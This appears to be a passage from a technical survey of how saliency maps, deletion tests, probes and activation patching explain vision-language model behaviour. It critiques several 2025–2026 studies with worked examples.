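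Halpern replied by changing the definition. The modified version lets us hold other things fixed only as they actually were. The coffee had no poison in it, so we can't suppose that it did, and the antidote alone is no longer a cause. The right-hand dog is in the photograph, so we can't treat it as absent while testing the other dog either. The smallest change that removes the answer is now to take away both dogs, so the two together are the cause and each is only "part of a cause". The reply is incomplete because the antidote and the absence of poison together still form a cause, and Halpern admits that intuitions may differ about this.

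Chockler and Halpern use the modified definition for image classifiers, and they define an explanation separately. An explanation is a smallest set of pixels whose values guarantee the answer in every picture under consideration, such as all partly covered versions of the photograph. At least one of the pixels must also belong to a cause. For the dogs, causes and explanations come out as opposites:

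| | Either dog is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (modified definition) | The two dogs together | Each dog separately |
| Explanation | Each dog separately | The two dogs together |
| Responsibility of each dog, based on causes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility of each dog, based on explanations | 1 | 1/2 |

The bottom two rows turn these definitions into scores that a map could show. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the version based on causes, which is 1 divided by the sum of the cause's size and the number of other things held fixed. Chockler and colleagues define "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, but their algorithm computes $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other regions that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the answer. For the dogs this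 gives 1/2 and 1, which matches the version based on causes. A map of "responsibility" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it shows.

Another objection is that this approach treats pixels as independent, which they are not in a real photograph. A dog's ear usually appears with a dog's nose, for example. Chockler and colleagues reply that this is a correlation, not a causal link between pixels, because covering the ear in an image file doesn't change the nose. This seems right about the file, but it doesn't show how the model responds to a nose without an ear, which is again the problem of unfamiliar pictures.

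No test on pictures can show which of two redundant regions produced the answer. If a VLM searches from left to right and stops at the first dog, the left-hand dog produces the answer and the right-hand one plays no part, but the scores for "Is there a dog?" are the same four as before. Halpern treats a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. To identify only Suzy's throw as the cause, Halpern adds variables that record whose rock hit the bottle. The equivalent for a VLM would be a record of its internal steps, but the causal model that Chockler and Halpern use for a classifier has only pixels and an output.

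### When the question is enough

In a VLM, the text can make an image region redundant. A model asked the colour of the banana in a photograph may answer "yellow" because the photograph shows a yellow banana, because bananas are usually yellow, or for both reasons. The tendency to give the answer that the text alone makes likely is called a language prior. If it is strong enough, deleting the banana doesn't change the answer.

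In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) show this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a hand-drawn box around the racket as the map. The deletion curve stayed nearly flat, so a map that marked exactly the right object got a very poor score. They also consider the extreme case of a model that is always certain because either input alone is enough. Every deletion and insertion curve then has an area of 1, which is the worst possible score for deletion and a perfect score for insertion, so neither test can distinguish a correct map from a random one.

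Ky and colleagues call the human box an "oracle", which assumes that the model used the region inside it. If the model answered from the question alone, a map that marks the racket is unfaithful to the model's behaviour and should fail the deletion test. The failure is misleading only if the model did use the racket but the text would have been enough without it. A flat curve is consistent with both cases. They also replaced patches with heavily blurred ones, so some of the flatness could come from shapes that were still visible after blurring.

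Ky and colleagues then tested eight mapping methods and a random control on three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They took questions from RePOPE, CVBench and MMStar because the makers of these collections had tried to keep language priors out. Each method ranked the image patches and the words of the question. The researchers scored each ranking by its insertion area minus its deletion area, then compared the methods' order by score on images with their order on text. The rank correlation was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, whose questions are meant to require the image.

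They call this an "evaluation collapse", but low agreement between the rankings doesn't prove that either test is broken, because a method could be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. The scores for individual models are more worrying. For Qwen2.5-VL, the image scores of all eight methods and the random control were between −0.005 and 0.008 on every collection, whereas the text scores on CVBench ran from −0.306 to 0.610. The image scores were so close together that the order of the methods was largely noise. Either the model's answers hardly depended on the details that blurring removes, or none of the eight methods ranked the patches noticeably better than chance. The image test worked much better on InternVL-3.5, where attention rollout scored 0.212 on MMStar and the random control scored −0.005.

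### Scoring the image and the text together

Ky and colleagues propose a measure that removes evidence from both inputs at once. They call it synergistic faithfulness, the name that Agarwal had given to a different condition. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the image patches and of the question's words. The deletion half of the measure is

$$\text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

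This is the interaction term from the two-dog example, with the marked patches and the marked words in place of the two dogs. The insertion half starts from an empty image and an empty question and adds the marked parts. The final score is the average of the two halves over all values of $k$.

| Method | Mean score | Advantage over random, adjusted for model and question |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
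| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to networks with attention, while TAM and LLaVA-CAM were designed for VLMs. Ky and colleagues infer that TAM and LLaVA-CAM mostly highlight conspicuous objects. In one example, the question was how many scarves a picture contained, and both methods highlighted a bright red mat. With so many questions, the advantages of AttnLRP and rollout are statistically clear, but they are small compared with the variation between questions (standard deviation 0.13 to 0.14 for these two methods).

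The main evidence for the measure is its correlation of 0.92 with the exact Shapley interaction index on 200 examples. It takes 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index. But the index is exact only for a very coarse version of the problem, in which the marked patches form one unit, the marked words form another, and everything else is shuffled into six mixed groups. The index averages the interaction over every combination of those six groups. Two of these combinations, the one with all the groups present and the one with none, are the two halves of the new measure. Together they carry two sevenths of the weight, so some agreement was guaranteed. The correlation shows that the new measure approximates the coarse index well, but it does not show whether a faithful map should have a high interaction at all.

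A short calculation, which Ky and colleagues do not make, suggests that it often shouldn't. Suppose that one patch holds all the evidence in the image and one word holds all the evidence in the text, and that a correct map ranks each of them first. If either is enough for the answer, then as soon as both have gone the formula gives

$$0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$$

and the insertion half gives −1 as well. In a random map, the chance that the patch and the word are both among the fraction $k$ already removed is $k^2$, which averages 1/3 over all values of $k$. The same steps cover the other cases:

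| How the answer depends on the inputs | Correct map | Random map | Map that ranks the evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Either is enough | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| The text alone decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure gives high scores to correct maps when the answer requires combining the inputs. When the inputs are redundant, the case the measure was meant to handle, it gives a correct map the lowest score and the most misleading map the highest. Averaging scores over both kinds of question can cancel out the two effects.

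The damage to their benchmark may be limited in practice. All the average scores were positive, so cases in which the model needed both inputs probably outweighed the redundant ones, as a model can seldom answer correctly without the question. The case in the bottom row of the table may be a more common problem. If the VLM answered "yes" about the tennis racket because of the question alone, the new measure gives the human box and a random map both a score of 0. The same would happen with Agarwal's pneumonia model, which used only the word "cough".

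A researcher could avoid most of these problems by running the model four times before testing any map: with the image and text together, the image alone, the text alone, and neither. The interaction of those four scores shows whether the two inputs provide the same information or complement each other. The measure is easy to interpret only for questions that require both inputs.

### What a flat curve can mean

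When a deletion curve stays flat as the marked region disappears, the map may be wrong. But the region may also be redundant, or the model may not have used the image. Two further runs, one with no image at all and one with only the marked region, help to tell these apart:

| Why the curve is flat | Score without any image | Score with only the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| The map marks the wrong region | Falls | Stays low |
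| Another region holds the same evidence | Falls | Recovers |
| The text holds the same evidence | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The model did not use the image | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The wrong map and the redundant region have separate rows, but the tests can't always distinguish them. Suppose a map marks only the cat's ears. If the ears are deleted, the model can still recognise the cat in two other ways, and if only the ears are shown, it can't recognise the cat. The map would look wrong, although the ears are part of a real explanation. Testing the ears together with other parts would show this, but the number of combinations doubles with every part added.

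When a model answers that something is absent, a deletion test can wrongly suggest that it didn't use the image. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that finds no tumour in a brain scan. A tumour could have been anywhere, so every pixel matters equally and a saliency map has no obvious ranking to show. Deleting patches adds no evidence of a tumour, so the answer should not change, and a blank image would probably get the same answer even though the model may have used the whole scan. The deletion curve will often be just as flat when a VLM correctly answers that an image contains no tennis racket.

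Deleting parts of the image, or even all of it, cannot show whether the model ignored the image or used it alongside text that was enough on its own, because the score stays the same in both cases. Changing the image so that it contradicts the text is more informative. If a VLM answers "green" when shown a green banana, it can use the colour in the image, and both the image and the text may have supported its earlier answer of "yellow". If it still answers "yellow", its answer follows the text, though it may also have detected the green.

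## Visual information the model holds but does not use

When a VLM calls a green banana "yellow", the output alone can't show whether the model encoded the green. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

Suppose someone edits a photograph of an ostrich to give it three legs, and asks a VLM how many legs the animal has. One can make several claims about the extra leg, and each needs its own evidence:

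| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The image shows the leg | A person can count three legs |
| The model's internal state contains the count | A probe can read "three" from the state |
| The answer depends on the leg | Changing the leg, or the state that contains the count, changes the output |

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal state, leaving the model itself unchanged. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers $h = (h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ records how much the animal looks like a bird and $h_2$ records its number of legs. The model's score for "two" and the probe's reading are

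$$\text{score} = w^\top h, \qquad \text{reading} = v^\top h$$

If $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the probe reads the count perfectly, but the count has no effect on the score. We can't detect this from the probe's accuracy, because that accuracy depends on $v$, while the model's answer depends on $w$. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same result in controlled tests on text, where probes accurately read properties that the task did not require.

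A probe can also learn, through its own training, a pattern that the model does not use. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, a probe was 97.5% accurate on real labels and 91.9% accurate on random ones.

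*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example with pictures, where the question was which of two objects was closer. On computer-rendered scenes, a probe on the state from which one VLM produces its answer predicted the letter of the correct option up to 91.3% of the time, but the model did not always choose that letter.

### Blurring the region a question asks about

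Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combines probes with a kind of deletion test. A program finds the part of the picture that the question mentions, such as a spoon, and blurs it. A sensitivity index then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move:

$$\text{VSI}(x,q;f) = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version, $q$ the question and $f$ the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the index is below 0.05. This allows for more movement than the word suggests. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and "no" takes up the rest, the index is

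$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.80} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} \approx 0.037$$

Zhang tested six VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three collections of questions about visible content. Depending on the model and the collection, 40 to 97% of samples were insensitive. The models still made some use of the pictures. When one model was tested on 200 samples, 41.5% were insensitive to blurring the region, but only 6% to blurring the whole picture.

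Zhang then trained probes on the last layer of each VLM's vision encoder, using 83 samples on which one of the models had been insensitive. The probes distinguished blurred pictures from intact ones with 0.72 to 0.79 accuracy (chance is 0.5). Blurring changed the most likely next token on only 2 to 11% of the same samples. Zhang infers that the encoder carries the evidence but the language model does not pass it on to the output.

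The measurements support only a weaker conclusion. The probes learned to detect blur, which can be visible whether the patch contains a spoon or a fork, so an encoder could register the blur without representing the object. Zhang also subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and treats the result, 0.66 to 0.71, as the gap between encoder and output. But a probe that had learned nothing would still score about 0.5, giving a gap of 0.39 to 0.48.

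A model may also be right to keep its answer after the blur. A blurred object beside a soup bowl is still probably a spoon. In POPE, one of the three collections, half of the questions are normally about objects that aren't in the picture. Zhang's program blurred the whole picture when it found no matching object, but this happened for fewer than 3% of the POPE questions, so it must have marked some region for most of the absent objects too. Blurring that region shouldn't change a correct "no", as with the absent tennis racket.

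The error rates fit this explanation. For one model on POPE, 10.5% of answers were wrong in the least sensitive fifth of samples, and none were wrong in the most sensitive fifth. Insensitive answers were more likely to be wrong, but about nine in ten were still correct. On another collection, the more sensitive samples had the higher error rate, 25% compared with 15%.

The models also tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang suggests that similar pretraining caused this. Alternatively, some pictures may contain enough context to answer the question without the blurred region. Asking people about the blurred pictures would help to decide between these explanations. The clearest failures are 11 samples on which three models were all insensitive, confident and wrong.

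### Counting the legs of a three-legged ostrich

A better test would use a probe for the answer itself and a change to the picture that makes a different answer correct. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) does both. It uses 197 pairs of pictures, each made up of a normal picture and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal or pieces on a chessboard. A VLM with 3 billion parameters counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 normal pictures, it gave the same answer after the edit.

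For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to read a number from 1 to 9 from the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. The training images were ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly, so the probes could not have learned to recognise the edits. In 49.8% of the failures where the model gave the familiar count, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% before the familiar count became dominant. For a related model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 62.5%.

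This is much closer to showing that the model held the answer. In the remaining failures, half for one model and over a third for the other, no layer met the standard, so the model may not have registered the extra leg. The figures could also be somewhat too high, because a reading that varies from layer to layer has several opportunities to match the right number by chance. Comparing how often it matches an equally close wrong number would show how large this effect is.

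To find out when the evidence affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. They ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the normal picture but, at one layer, replaced the last position's state with the one from its run on the edited picture. They then measured how far this shifted the log-odds from the familiar count towards the edited one.

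| State copied from the edited picture | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Layers 4 to 10 | Negligible |
| Layer 27, before its attention step | 0.067 |
| Layer 27, after its attention step | 0.227 |
| Last layer | 0.301 |

Copying the state at the last layer reproduces the model's output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit. An effect of this size multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by $e^{0.301} \approx 1.35$. The edits did affect the model's output, but seldom by enough to change the answer.

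About three quarters of the effect was in place after the attention step of layer 27, and less than a quarter before it. Attention brings in information from other positions, so most of the evidence that influenced the answer seems to have reached the last position at this step. The count the probes could read there in earlier layers had little effect, but that doesn't prove the model discarded it. After a swap in the middle layers, the later layers could still read the normal picture's visual tokens and may have overwritten the copied count.

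Zhou and colleagues made these swaps in only one model. In two others, they checked whether a change in the probe's reading predicted a change in the output. The link was weak or variable until the later layers. A strong link at the last layer is expected, because the model computes its output from that layer's state.

Retraining the smallest model's language part raised its accuracy on edited pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%. This suggests that the vision encoder was already supplying enough information to count. But the training pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures, so the model may have partly learned to expect unusual counts.

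Other work supports the general pattern. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that probes could read visual properties at several layers, but swapping states influenced the answers only at some. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) tested two VLMs on three visual attributes and concluded that failing to use visual evidence is a bigger problem than failing to encode it.

### Answers that survive damage to the picture

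Zhou and colleagues then measured how often models keep their answers and scores as a picture loses detail. They tested three VLMs on twelve benchmarks, blurring each picture in seven steps until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | LLaVA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer at every blur level | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |
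| Same answer at the strongest blur | 49.2% | 45.2% | 57.6% |
| Same answer with 25, 50 and 75% of the picture covered | 48.1% | 53.4% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy with the intact picture | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy with no picture | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |

The blur figures are averages over the benchmarks, while the others are averages over all 42,078 questions.

A model that uses visual information well could produce results like those on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, even though they look especially bad. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Suppose a model reads clear pictures accurately and answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object. If "no" is the right answer to about half of the questions, heavy blur would leave about half of its answers unchanged, nearly all of those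 would be correct, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 50%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence survives, but in this example we learn little from an unchanged answer even when no evidence survives.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) first removed a random 75% of the visual tokens from two VLMs, which lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE. They suggest that the tokens may be redundant, that coarse information may be enough for the benchmark, or that the text may favour the right answer. They removed the tokens after the vision encoder. Tokens from different parts of a picture had become very similar in the encoder's deep layers, so the remaining tokens may have carried much of the information in the removed ones.

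Lan and colleagues therefore edited the pictures themselves. They took POPE questions about objects that were present, then blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. These are the shares of "yes" answers to whether the picture contained the original object:

| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
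|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Many of the "yes" answers about blacked-out objects may be reasonable, because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove, on a baseball field, is decent evidence of a glove. But when something else replaced the glove, "yes" was wrong, and the models still gave that answer 27 to 63% of the time.

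In every model, replacing the object lowered the share of "yes" answers more than covering it did. If the two sets of pictures are comparable, the models seem to treat a covered object partly as hidden rather than absent. A deletion test could then underestimate how much a model uses an object, because covering the object removes evidence that it is there without adding evidence that it isn't.

Counting changed answers also misses some use of the picture. Lan and colleagues found that the log-odds of "yes" against "no" fell after each edit, often without changing the answer. A deletion test with fixed-answer scoring would detect that fall. Every model they tested dropped to roughly chance level on POPE when given no picture.

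### Text that a model can read but fails to use

It is easier to show that a model has the evidence when the evidence is written text, because the model can copy it out. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, turned passages containing the answers to 300 questions into images. With letters 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the answer for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly when given its own transcript, but only 55.7% when given the image. Shi calls this 10.7-point difference the read–use gap.

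To test whether the model read the text correctly while transcribing but misread it while answering, Shi translated the visual tokens' internal states into words during the answering runs. The words of the correct answer were just as readable when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. At the best layer, they were among the top five candidates on 17% of the relevant tokens in both cases, compared with 4% for other words from the same image. Most wrong answers were other names or things from the passage, which also suggests that the model had read the text but picked the wrong part of it.

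The gap shrank to 3.8 points with letters 24 pixels high, so a model may need a sharper image to use text than to copy it. Some newer models also have a much smaller gap. On a smaller set of 90 questions, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points, which is within the margin of error, and Gemini 4 had none. Shi found that models that write out their thinking usually quote the passage before answering. When Shi made two of these models answer without thinking first, gaps of 11 and 13 points appeared.

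### Descriptions of absent pictures

A model can also appear to use visual evidence that it never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models from 2025 about pictures that were not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models confidently described details of the missing picture over 60% of the time on average. On six benchmarks, models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the pictures were removed.

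That ratio understates how much the pictures mattered, because it includes lucky guesses. On one set of four-option questions, for example, GPT-5.1 was right 76% of the time with pictures and 48% without, while random guessing would give 25%. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Using patterns in the text, it beat the leading VLMs on a held-out test, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

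Without the picture, GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they kept the original prompt. A researcher who tests a model without the image to help explain a flat deletion curve should therefore keep the original prompt. Otherwise, the test may underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

None of this shows that a model ignores a picture when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images". In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two VLMs for signs of a model ignoring its picture. They labelled a response to a picture as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture. Given the internal states for one mirage-like and one normal response to the same picture, their best probes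 could tell which was which up to 97% of the time. But the picture and the text may both have supported a mirage-like answer, as with the yellow banana. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave the cause of the difference in internal states to later work.

### Maps of what a model holds and what it uses

Researchers can map the information a model holds by applying a probe to each visual token. In *CueClash* (2026), for instance, a probe on the visual tokens entering the language model explained 86% of the variation in depth across scenes. The depth maps that the models drew lost much of this information. A map of the information a model uses must instead show how much the output changes when researchers alter each patch.

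For the three-legged ostrich, these maps could look very different. Suppose the model answers "two" although a probe can read "three" from its state. A map of what the model holds should mark the extra leg. But if the model uses the leg at all, the leg counts against "two", so deleting it would probably make "two" slightly more likely. A map that ranked the leg first would then have a deletion curve that rises at the start, and it could score worse than a random order. That result is correct if the map is meant to show what supported the answer, but it does not show that the model failed to register the leg.

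Maps of which visual tokens a model uses can also be hard to match with objects in the image. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) measured how much individual visual tokens affected a VLM's output and found that the most influential ones often lay outside the region the question was about. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, the tokens the model uses may carry information from other parts of the image.

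The difference matters to a developer trying to fix the ostrich error. If no probe can find the third leg in the model's state, sharper images or a better vision encoder might help. If a probe can read the count, training the language model to give it more weight seems more promising. A deletion test would give a nearly flat curve for the leg in both cases, so the developer would also need the probe.

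## Deletion results and the model's internal mechanism

Like the flat deletion curve for the ostrich's third leg, a steep curve can't show what happened inside the model, for a simple reason:

1. A deletion curve depends only on the model's outputs for a series of altered images.
2. Two different computations can give the same outputs for all of those images.
3. They then have the same deletion curve, so the curve can't show which of them the model performs.

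Suppose a picture contains six dots in two rows of three. One program scans the patches in reading order and adds one to a running total for each dot. Another counts each row separately and adds the two results. Both answer "six", both answer "five" if someone paints over a dot, and they agree about every other picture too. A saliency map that marks the six dots therefore gets the same deletion score for both programs. The map correctly shows what the answer depends on, but it doesn't show whether the program kept a running total.

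A map made from attention weights has the same problem, since a hand-drawn map with the same ranking would get the same score.

### What masked pictures can rule out

Behaviour can still rule out many mechanisms. A third program might measure the total dark area and divide it by the area of one dot. It would agree with the other two whenever whole dots disappear. But if someone covers half a dot, it would get 5.5, while the others would still count six (assuming they accept half a dot as a dot). If a model answers "six" here, we can rule out the third program with a single picture.

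This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to test a model on many kinds of altered picture. An image of 784 patches has $2^{784}$ masked versions, a number with 237 digits, and one deletion curve uses only 785 of them. Moving or recolouring objects would add more tests. But a new picture rules out a mechanism only if that mechanism would produce a different output from the model's. The running total and the row counts would produce the same output for every picture, so testing more pictures cannot distinguish them.

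Two mechanisms that give the same answers on every tested picture may still disagree on an unusual one that nobody tested, so it matters which one a model has. The difference also matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, as with the ostrich error.

A model's architecture can rule out further mechanisms. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, point out that a VLM can't keep a running record of its progress as it writes a long list. What the model computes at one word can reach later words only in higher layers, so a record passed from word to word would soon run out of layers. The model has to work out its progress again at every word from the words it has already written.

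### How a model keeps its place in a list

Gandikota and colleagues then investigated how Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, does this. They showed it strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked it, for example, for the letter inside each heart. The model lists the letters from left to right. To avoid repeating itself, it could track how many letters it has written, which panels it has already used, or how far along the strip it is. All three methods would produce the same list.

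To separate them, the researchers used activation patching, the method that traced most of the ostrich edit's effect to layer 27. In one run, the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied its internal state at the latest comma into a run on another strip, just before the model wrote its first letter. That strip had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, so each hypothesis predicted a different answer:

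| What the copied state records | Panel the next letter should come from |
|---|---|
| Two letters written | 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 used | 1 |
| Finished up to panel 4 | 6 |

Copying the state at layer 20 made the model answer from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, while copying it at layers 13 to 18 made the model answer from panel 3 in 78 to 91% of cases. The model had therefore also counted the letters, but by layer 20 it was using the position.

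The researchers also ran a purely behavioural test in which they started the list with the letter from the third matching panel. The model went on to the fourth panel in 64.4% of cases and back to the second in 34.4%. This result also favours position, but less clearly, because a model that counted the one letter already listed would go to the second panel.

Patching can only distinguish between hypotheses that predict different results, so this experiment would not have ruled out a fourth hypothesis that also predicted the result in panel 6. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could match its internal states under intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Internal evidence can distinguish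 between mechanisms that ordinary outputs can't, but more than one mechanism may still fit the evidence.

### Tokens that hold more than their own patch

Drawing a token's score on its patch can also mislead, because attention moves information between positions. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case. In the largest version of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, about 2% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers were mostly on plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours, and they appeared only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

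Darcet and colleagues trained simple probes to read different kinds of information from a single token:

| What the probe had to find | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the token's own patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the token's own patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the picture (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the picture (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

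Researchers infer that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture. If a saliency map gives one of these tokens a high score, it highlights an uninformative patch, such as a piece of empty sky. Painting over that patch might not change the model's output, even though the model used the token.

These measurements come from vision encoders tested alone, but Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in OpenCLIP, which, like the encoders of many VLMs, learned to match images with text. When the researchers trained the networks with a few spare tokens that belonged to no patch, the outliers disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead adds spare tokens to models that are already trained. In VLMs, this improved the match between the text and the relevant parts of the image. A map from a model with spare tokens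 may look cleaner, but it leaves out the information that the model stores in those tokens.

Information about the whole picture can also pass through the words of the prompt. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked a VLM with 76 billion parameters to describe 80 photographs, and blocked attention between selected tokens. When the words of the answer couldn't attend to the visual tokens, the model still named many of the same objects, and its agreement with its original descriptions was 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When only the words of the prompt, "describe the image", couldn't attend to the visual tokens, agreement fell to zero.

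The score of zero may partly reflect confusion, because the model had never worked this way in training, though the answer could still attend to the picture directly. The score of 0.4 is easier to interpret, because the answer could only have got that information through the words of the request. An attention map like that of Hutchinson and colleagues adds up the attention from answer tokens to visual tokens, so it leaves out this route. Fine details seemed to come directly from visual tokens at the matching location, so the map may be better for a small axis label than for the general shape of a chart.

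Removing pixels and removing an internal token are therefore different interventions. Suppose that a bar in a chart provides 6 units of evidence, and that the encoder leaves 2 in the bar's own token and moves 4 to a token in the empty margin. The losses would be:

| | Bar | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paint over the pixels | 6 | 0 |
| Remove the token after the encoder | 2 | 4 |

The correct map ranks the bar first when the test deletes pixels and the margin first when it deletes tokens, so a map that is correct for one test would do badly on the other.

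### Are influential tokens in the wrong place?

S and colleagues used activation patching to reach their finding that the most influential tokens often lie outside the region in question. They began with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They ran it on the original picture, on a noisy copy, and on the noisy copy with one token's state restored from the original run. The causal effect of a token is the share of the lost score that it brings back:

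$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

They then compared this effect with the overlap between the token's patch $P$ and a box $B$ around the target:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

The correlation was 0.062 over 100 samples and between −0.02 and 0.09 in six VLMs. The main example is a token with an effect of 0.718 but an overlap of only 0.049.

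But the example doesn't show that the token lay outside the target. A patch is much smaller than most boxes, so its overlap is low even when it lies entirely inside one. A patch inside a box the size of 20 patches has an overlap of 1/20, or 0.05. The token in the example could lie entirely inside a box of about 20.4 patches or partly outside a smaller one, and we can't tell which from the overlap score.

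The correlation is also hard to interpret. Suppose a picture has 196 patches, the box covers 20 of them, and a single patch inside the box has the entire effect. The evidence is then exactly where it should be, but the correlation is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 \times 176}{20 \times 195}} \approx 0.21$$

Combining pictures can lower the correlation further, because a patch inside a large box gets a smaller overlap score than one inside a small box. A correlation of 0.062 is still low, but it is much closer than it looks to what good localisation would produce. It would be clearer to compare the share of the total effect inside the box with the share of the picture the box covers, which are 100% and about 10% in this example.

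S and colleagues may still be right, because several other tokens with strong effects had no overlap with the target, and the background tokens in DINOv2 give a reason to expect this. But the size of the effects also depended on how the researchers damaged the pictures. For one VLM, the largest effects averaged 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur. Activation patching measures recovery from one kind of damage, so it has its own version of the replacement problem.

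### Heads that direct the model to an object

Other researchers look for the attention heads that carry information from the relevant region to the answer. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of six-panel comic strips. They ranked the model's 1,152 heads by how much attention each gave to the panel it was asked about. They forced the top 100 heads to attend to a panel the researchers chose while the model answered a question about the whole strip. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they did the same with 100 other heads and 16.7% for guessing.

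The method worked less well on some other models, reaching at most 39% on two LLaVA models and 8.3% on Bunny, a smaller VLM. Gandikota and Bau suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that such heads emerge only when developers train the vision encoder and language model together. If they are right, an attention map that works on one VLM may have no counterpart in another.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, disabled heads instead of redirecting them. They asked models to give the coordinates of a box around a described object, and ranked heads by how much they attended to that object while the model wrote its answer. Disabling the top 20 heads reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, with large drops in all eleven VLMs they tested. Disabling 20 random heads had little effect.

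The models still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place, so the intervention had not simply stopped them from working. The same heads also mattered for other kinds of question. On one spatial reasoning test, disabling these heads reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 78.2% to 36.9%, while disabling random heads reduced it to 76.4%.

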